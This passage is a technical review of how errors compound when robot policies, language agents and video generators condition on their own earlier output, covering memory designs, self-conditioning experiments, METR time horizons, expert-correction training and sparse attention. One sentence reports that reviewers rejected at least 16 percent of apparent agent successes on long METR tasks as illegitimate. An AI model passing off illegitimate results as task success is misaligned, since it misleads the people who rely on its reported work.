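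Compression can make old errors fade, although useful facts may fade with them. Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2026), in *ELMUR*, give each network layer $M$ memory slots and divide a run into segments of $L$ steps. Once the slots are full, each segment updates the oldest one, blending a share $\lambda$ of new content with $1-\lambda$ of the old. The old content therefore loses half its weight after about

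$$M L\,\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\lambda)}$$

steps. With 8 slots, segments of 10 steps and $\lambda = 0.5$, that is 80 steps. The rule treats mistakes and facts alike, so the network must learn to write the right things. It can do this well in a simple case, since the policy always succeeded in a simulated maze that required it to remember one cue for up to a million steps. That result, too, is final success.

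### Fourteen designs on one benchmark

These systems use different robots, tasks and networks, so their success rates are hard to compare. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) added 14 memory designs to the same pretrained policy and tested them and four existing methods on 16 simulated tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for some of them, on average and on four of the tasks.

| Memory | All 16 tasks | Repeat a pick-and-place | Stop a moving cube on time | Find a covered cube | Retrace a pattern |
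|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 42.9 | 6.7 | 22.2 | 2.9 |
| Best recurrent design | 22.4 | 63.8 | 4.0 | 22.4 | 3.1 |
| Text subtasks with locations | 32.7 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 6.7 |
| *MemER* | 42.4 | 79.3 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 16.7 |
| Frames at regular intervals | 44.5 | 87.3 | 42.0 | 25.1 | 53.6 |
| Correct text subtasks from the simulator | 84.1 | 100.0 | 49.7 | 95.0 | 97.0 |

No design was best at every task. Text was good for counting, while frames were better for timing and for copying movements. On a real robot, text again did better at counting fruit (9 successes in 10 runs, against 6 for frames), and frames did better at redrawing a pattern (8 against 2). People scored 90.5 percent in the simulated tasks, but they only had to choose the next step while a program carried it out perfectly.

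Recurrent memory did poorly, in contrast to Guan and colleagues' results. Dai and colleagues suspect that adding a few recurrent layers to a pretrained policy made training unstable. How the memory entered the network also mattered. The policy with regularly spaced frames succeeded 44.5 percent of the time when the frames adjusted the signals in the part that produces actions, and 30.7 percent when they were added to the ordinary input. Both versions selected frames in the same way, so the gap can't be due to what the memory stored.

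The text policy's success rate rose from 32.7 to 84.1 percent when the simulator supplied the correct subtasks, so most of its failures came from choosing the wrong subtask or location rather than from poor movement. The model that wrote the subtasks received its own earlier ones as input, so its mistakes could have compounded. But Dai and colleagues measured only final success, so their results can't show whether it chose wrongly because of earlier mistakes or because it misread the current image.

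Their demonstrations also included small deliberate deviations followed by recoveries, so every design could learn some corrections. Repeating the comparison without these recoveries might have shown which kinds of memory depend on them most, but they did not do this.

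## Language agents and video generators that read their own output

All language models receive their own earlier output as input, as did the model that wrote subtasks in the RoboMME tests. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token joins the input for the next. A language agent also issues commands, such as opening a file or running a test, and the results join the same text, so its history mixes its own output with facts from outside. Researchers can edit this text freely, which is hard to do with a robot's past, so they can test directly whether old errors cause new ones.

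### Why long outputs need not fail

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that language models that read their own output are doomed when that output is long. If each token is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ tokens are correct is $(1-e)^n$. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that an error rate of 1 percent gives a 37 percent chance for 100 tokens. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is 0.004 percent.

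The same formula also has an optimistic reading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the length $H$ at which the success rate falls to $s$, given a chance $p$ of getting each step right:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets 99 percent of steps right can complete a 69-step task 50 percent of the time, and one that gets 99.9 percent right can complete a 693-step task at the same rate. A gain that looks tiny on a short test can make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

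Both readings assume that all steps are equally risky and that a single error ruins the result. Arbuzov and colleagues dispute the first assumption. They argue that only a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, carry much risk, and propose

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $k$ is the number of key tokens. They cite a measurement that about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. Suppose 90 of 1,000 tokens are key and have an error rate of 1 percent, while the rest have an error rate of 0.001 percent. The chance of a correct text is then 40 percent. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9 percent, the decay is still exponential, and for 10,000 tokens the chance is 0.01 percent. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore also suppose that $k$ grows more slowly than the text. They have not fitted the model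 to data, so this part is a conjecture.

Dropping the second assumption changes the result much more. Suppose an agent introduces an error with probability 0.01 per step, and finds and fixes an outstanding error with probability 0.2 per step. The chance that its work contains an error then levels off at $0.01/(0.01+0.2)$, or about 5 percent. If one error in 100 can't be undone, the chance of avoiding every such error decays exponentially, but slowly, to 90 percent after 1,000 steps and 37 percent after 10,000.

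Programming suits agents that correct their own errors because they can restore an earlier version of a file, and a failed test reveals an error in code, while no similar signal reveals a false date in an essay.

### How long agents work now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than the human.

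These horizons have grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure at the time, as reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

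METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

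The horizons also allow a rough test of the exponential formula. If fatal errors occurred at a constant rate, the 80 percent horizon would be $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.8 \approx 3.1$ times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the actual ratio at roughly four to ten across several models. For the best public models in early 2026, it quotes METR estimates of 1.5 hours at 80 percent and 12 hours at 50 percent. A constant error rate that gave 80 percent success at 1.5 hours would give only 17 percent at 12 hours.

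Success therefore falls more slowly with length than the formula predicts. Repair would have this effect, but so would differences between tasks of the same length. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures thus come from tasks the agent can't do rather than from random slips.

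METR's tasks are also self-contained and come with automatic checks, which probably makes errors easier to find and fix than in ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are much shorter, based on OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. On METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of apparent successes as illegitimate, according to Metavert.

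### When a model's errors lead to more errors

Repair fails if past errors make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested for this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. It must answer without writing out any reasoning. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately, so one wrong total did not automatically make every later turn count as wrong.

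Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

The model's accuracy could have fallen because the text was getting longer or because it was filling with the model's mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones at a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The length stayed about the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the errors.

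Both causes mattered. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, but larger models lost less. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even for these large models, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

They suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in their input. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may treat a series of wrong answers as a pattern to continue. This resembles self-delusion, in which a policy treats its own actions as evidence, but here the model isn't missing any facts, since the dictionary and all the earlier words are still in its input.

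Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to think before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards completing the task rather than producing likely text, and the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts somewhat afresh. The models' reasoning also did not refer back to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

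Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add at once with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested could add no more than about six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These models are from 2025, and the strongest models now are more capable.

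Two other remedies had limits. Asking models to check their earlier answers used up the available context and sometimes added new arithmetic errors. Deleting all but the last few turns helped a lot, but only because the running total contains everything the model needs from the past. An agent looking for a bug may need a file it read 50 turns ago, which this method would have deleted.

It is harder to tell how much self-conditioning matters in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agent runs and judged that something similar occurred in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). These judgments are subjective. An agent that repeats a mistake may have copied it from its history or may just be facing the same difficulty again.

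### Failed attempts as lessons and as bad examples

Later work makes the picture less one-sided. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes the harmful case with a simple formula. If the error rate is $\bar q$ with a clean history and each earlier error adds $c$ to it, the chance of an error at step $t$ is about

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}.$$

With $\bar q = 0.01$ and $c = 0.02$, the error rate grows from 1 percent at the first step to about 7 percent at step 100, and the expected number of errors over those 100 steps is about 3 instead of 1. The formula is only an illustration. It is not fitted to any model's behavior, and it assumes every past error does lasting harm.

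Agents can also learn from errors they have repaired. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined runs in which an agent recovered from one error and later made another. The agent recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5 percent of those of a different type. When the type was the same, 79.4 percent of the later recoveries took no more steps than the first. This suggests that a recorded recovery can serve as an example, though the difference in recovery rates may be partly because some types of error are easy to fix every time.

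A failed attempt is more dangerous when no recovery follows it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied why small language models repeat a command that has just failed. The error message gives the agent a reason not to repeat the command, but the command is now in the context, where the model can easily copy it. The experiment also used a neutral reply that didn't reveal whether the command had worked, in order to separate these two influences.

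Deleting a failed attempt from an agent's context restores the exact context that produced it, so an agent that always responds the same way to the same text will issue the same command again. To avoid this, the context has to change without containing the failed command, for example by replacing the attempt with a diagnosis of what went wrong.

### Expert corrections for software agents

Language agents often learn by imitation too, with a larger model as the expert. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far such agents drift from their expert when fixing software bugs. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students were two smaller models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on its recorded runs.

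Lauffer's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* compared two student models with an expert, running each model 50 times on each of ten problems. After every turn, a separate network turned the full history into a list of 4,096 numbers. The paper measured the gap between the student and expert distributions of these lists using the Fréchet distance, which is zero for identical bell-shaped distributions and grows as their averages or spreads differ. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. The distance between different samples of the expert's runs stayed low. The two students diverged from the expert by similar amounts, even though one was larger.

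This measures distribution shift directly but roughly. Each estimate used groups of ten runs, very few for describing a distribution over 4,096 numbers. Because every list represents the whole history, an early difference can remain in it after the student has returned to a sensible course. The measure also can't distinguish a mistake from another good way of fixing the bug.

Their remedy adapts DAgger to agents that work in many turns:

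1. The student starts on a problem.
2. At a random turn, up to the 30th, the expert takes over and finishes the task. The expert receives the student's history as if it were its own.
3. A program discards runs that fail the software's tests, and runs in which the agent repeats the same command three times in a row or reads files 20 or more times in a row.
4. The student trains on the expert's turns only.

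Unlike in DAgger, the expert finishes the task, so the tests can check whether the correction worked. This also takes less compute than labeling every turn, because the system has to reprocess the history only once, when the expert takes over.

The table shows how many problems the 32-billion-parameter student solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, after training on different additional data.

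| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 expert runs and 961 corrected runs | 39.0% |
| 2,000 expert runs and 961 corrected runs | 40.0% |
| Same, but training on the student's turns as well | 31.8% |
| Same, but keeping the repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The student trained on the mixture of 1,922 runs solved 23 more problems than the one trained on 2,000 ordinary expert runs, a difference of 4.6 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 6 points if the two scores came from independent sets of 500 problems, but they came from the same set, so it is probably smaller. The smaller student also showed a similar gain from corrections, so the evidence is fairly good but not conclusive. The final score of 40.0 percent is well above the 36.4 percent that Lauffer and colleagues measured for an earlier model of the same size,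 but about equal to the 40.2 percent that the earlier model's developers had published.

The result fits Sobol Mark and colleagues' coverage explanation for robots, since corrections helped more than a similar amount of ordinary expert data. But Lauffer and colleagues measured divergence only for the cloned students, so they did not show that students trained with corrections drifted less. When another language model sorted the failures, loops were at least as common after training with corrections as after training on 3,000 expert runs.

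The last two rows of the table show how easily agents learn unwanted behavior, even from runs that pass all the tests. Training on the student's own turns removed nearly all the benefit, although every run had ended in success. Repetitive runs made up under 4 percent of the data, but leaving them in lowered performance by 3.6 points.

Lauffer and colleagues also report that later handovers helped more. Success rates were 31.0 percent for handovers in turns 0–6, 32.4 percent for turns 7–15 and 32.6 percent for turns 16–30. The largest difference is eight problems, which could easily be chance.

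### Sparse attention as a source of error

Top-$k$ attention was meant to keep old errors out of new decisions in the robot policy HALO, but leaving out part of the history can also introduce errors. *Sparrow* (Zhou, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in reinforcement learning for language models, where a model writes many long solutions, a program checks them, and an algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. Writing the solutions takes most of the time, so engineers would like to use faster sparse attention for that step. But the model they are training uses dense attention, so it then learns from text that a slightly different policy wrote.

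For each token, they measured how much the two versions' predictions overlap. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities that dense and sparse attention give to token $x$, the overlap is

$$\alpha = \sum_x \min\big(p(x),\,q(x)\big).$$

It is 1 if the predictions are identical. If one version gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.7.

The overlap exceeded 0.999 for most tokens, even with very sparse attention, and a small minority of tokens caused the instability. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, training was stable when sparse attention used 4,096 past tokens and collapsed when it used 2,560, although the average overlap fell only from 0.977 to 0.968. The overlap at the fifth percentile, which only the worst 5 percent of tokens fall below, predicted stability much better. Of the four levels tested, 0.86 was the lowest at which training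 stayed stable, so the true limit may be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.86.

When the sparse version used a fixed number of past tokens, this mismatch grew as the text got longer. Zhou and colleagues therefore increased that number as the output grew, which kept the overlap for the worst tokens near 0.86. Training then worked about as well as with dense attention, and generation was 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast.

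The collapse depended on whether the dense model would plausibly have written the same text, not on how good the solutions were. A separate experiment generated 16 sparse solutions per problem and kept the best eight. This raised the average reward above that of dense generation, but the trained model still performed worse.

HALO should not have this mismatch, because it is designed to use the same selection in training and in action. *Sparrow* also selects past tokens in blocks of 16, which is faster but coarser than selecting them one by one. According to Zhou and colleagues, selecting individual tokens easily restores stability but doesn't save enough time.

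### Forgetting and drifting in video

Many video generators also build on their own output. They generate a few frames (a chunk) at a time by gradually removing noise, and use earlier frames as input for the next chunk. They may receive no outside information after the starting prompt or image. If a face comes out slightly too red, later frames can therefore copy the error and add to it, until the colors are far too strong.

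*FramePack* (2025) describes a trade-off in video generation between forgetting earlier content and drifting as errors accumulate. Relying on more past frames helps a generator preserve what a room looked like before the camera turned away, but it also passes on the errors in those frames. Weakening this dependence slows the spread of errors but increases forgetting.

*FramePack* addresses forgetting by giving older frames fewer tokens. If each frame gets half as many tokens as the next newer one, the whole history never takes more than twice as many tokens as the newest frame. To limit drift, it can generate some later frames early and then fill in the frames between them, so errors have less opportunity to build up from start to finish.

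*Self Forcing* (2025) changes the training instead. In the older method, called teacher forcing, a generator learns to continue real videos, so it never trains on its own flawed frames. With *Self Forcing*, it continues its own frames during training, and the loss is computed on the whole video. As in DAgger, training covers situations that the model creates, but no expert has to label them. In *Light Forcing*, Lv, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe this as a way to reduce errors caused by the mismatch between training and use.

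Lv and colleagues found that sparse attention can bring such errors back. They used a generator trained with *Self Forcing* to make short videos in seven chunks. Skipping 80 percent of the attention computation in the first chunk alone did more harm than skipping the same share in the other six. When only the first chunk was sparse, colors became oversaturated and the damage persisted even though all later chunks used dense attention. When only the first chunk was dense, the result was nearly as good as with dense attention throughout.

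They demonstrate this with example videos rather than measurements over many runs. One example shows that errors don't always grow. With 90 percent of the computation skipped, the video began as almost pure noise and became clearer over time, because the generator partly removed the noise in the earlier output it was reading.

Their method therefore uses dense attention for the first chunk and makes later chunks progressively sparser. It also selects past frames by content, because a sliding window of recent frames led to forgetting and repetitive motion. Generation became about 1.3 times as fast, with an overall quality score of 84.5 on VBench, a standard test for generated video. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention for Visual Generation*, warn that each omission slightly changes the features the network uses to choose what to attend to next, so one poor selection can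 lead to another.

### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

A robot's camera keeps supplying new observations, so a policy can correct its course even if its memory is full of mistakes. A video generator gets no new observations from outside, which makes drift more likely. But it also has more freedom, because many continuations of a video are equally acceptable and it can create the end before the middle, whereas a robot has to act in order.

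A robot's small sideways error can grow through the physics of the machine alone, whereas a wrong total in a text doesn't get worse until the model writes something else. A language agent can also often restore a file it has changed, but some of a robot's mistakes, such as spilling coffee, can't be undone.

The remedy that worked in Sinha and colleagues' experiment may also be hard to transfer to robots. A language agent can think for a minute before its next command, but a robot that chooses 50 actions a second can't do this at every step. A slower model that plans the robot's subtasks could.

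Similar symptoms may have different causes in robot policies and language models. Histories full of mistakes were unlike the data that Sobol Mark and colleagues' robot policies were trained on. Language models train on enormous amounts of text, in which wrong answers are common and may often lead to more wrong answers. A history of errors may therefore resemble their training data, and more errors may be its most likely continuation. If so, adding more text of the same kind would not cure self-conditioning, but examples that continue from an error to its correction might help both kinds of system.
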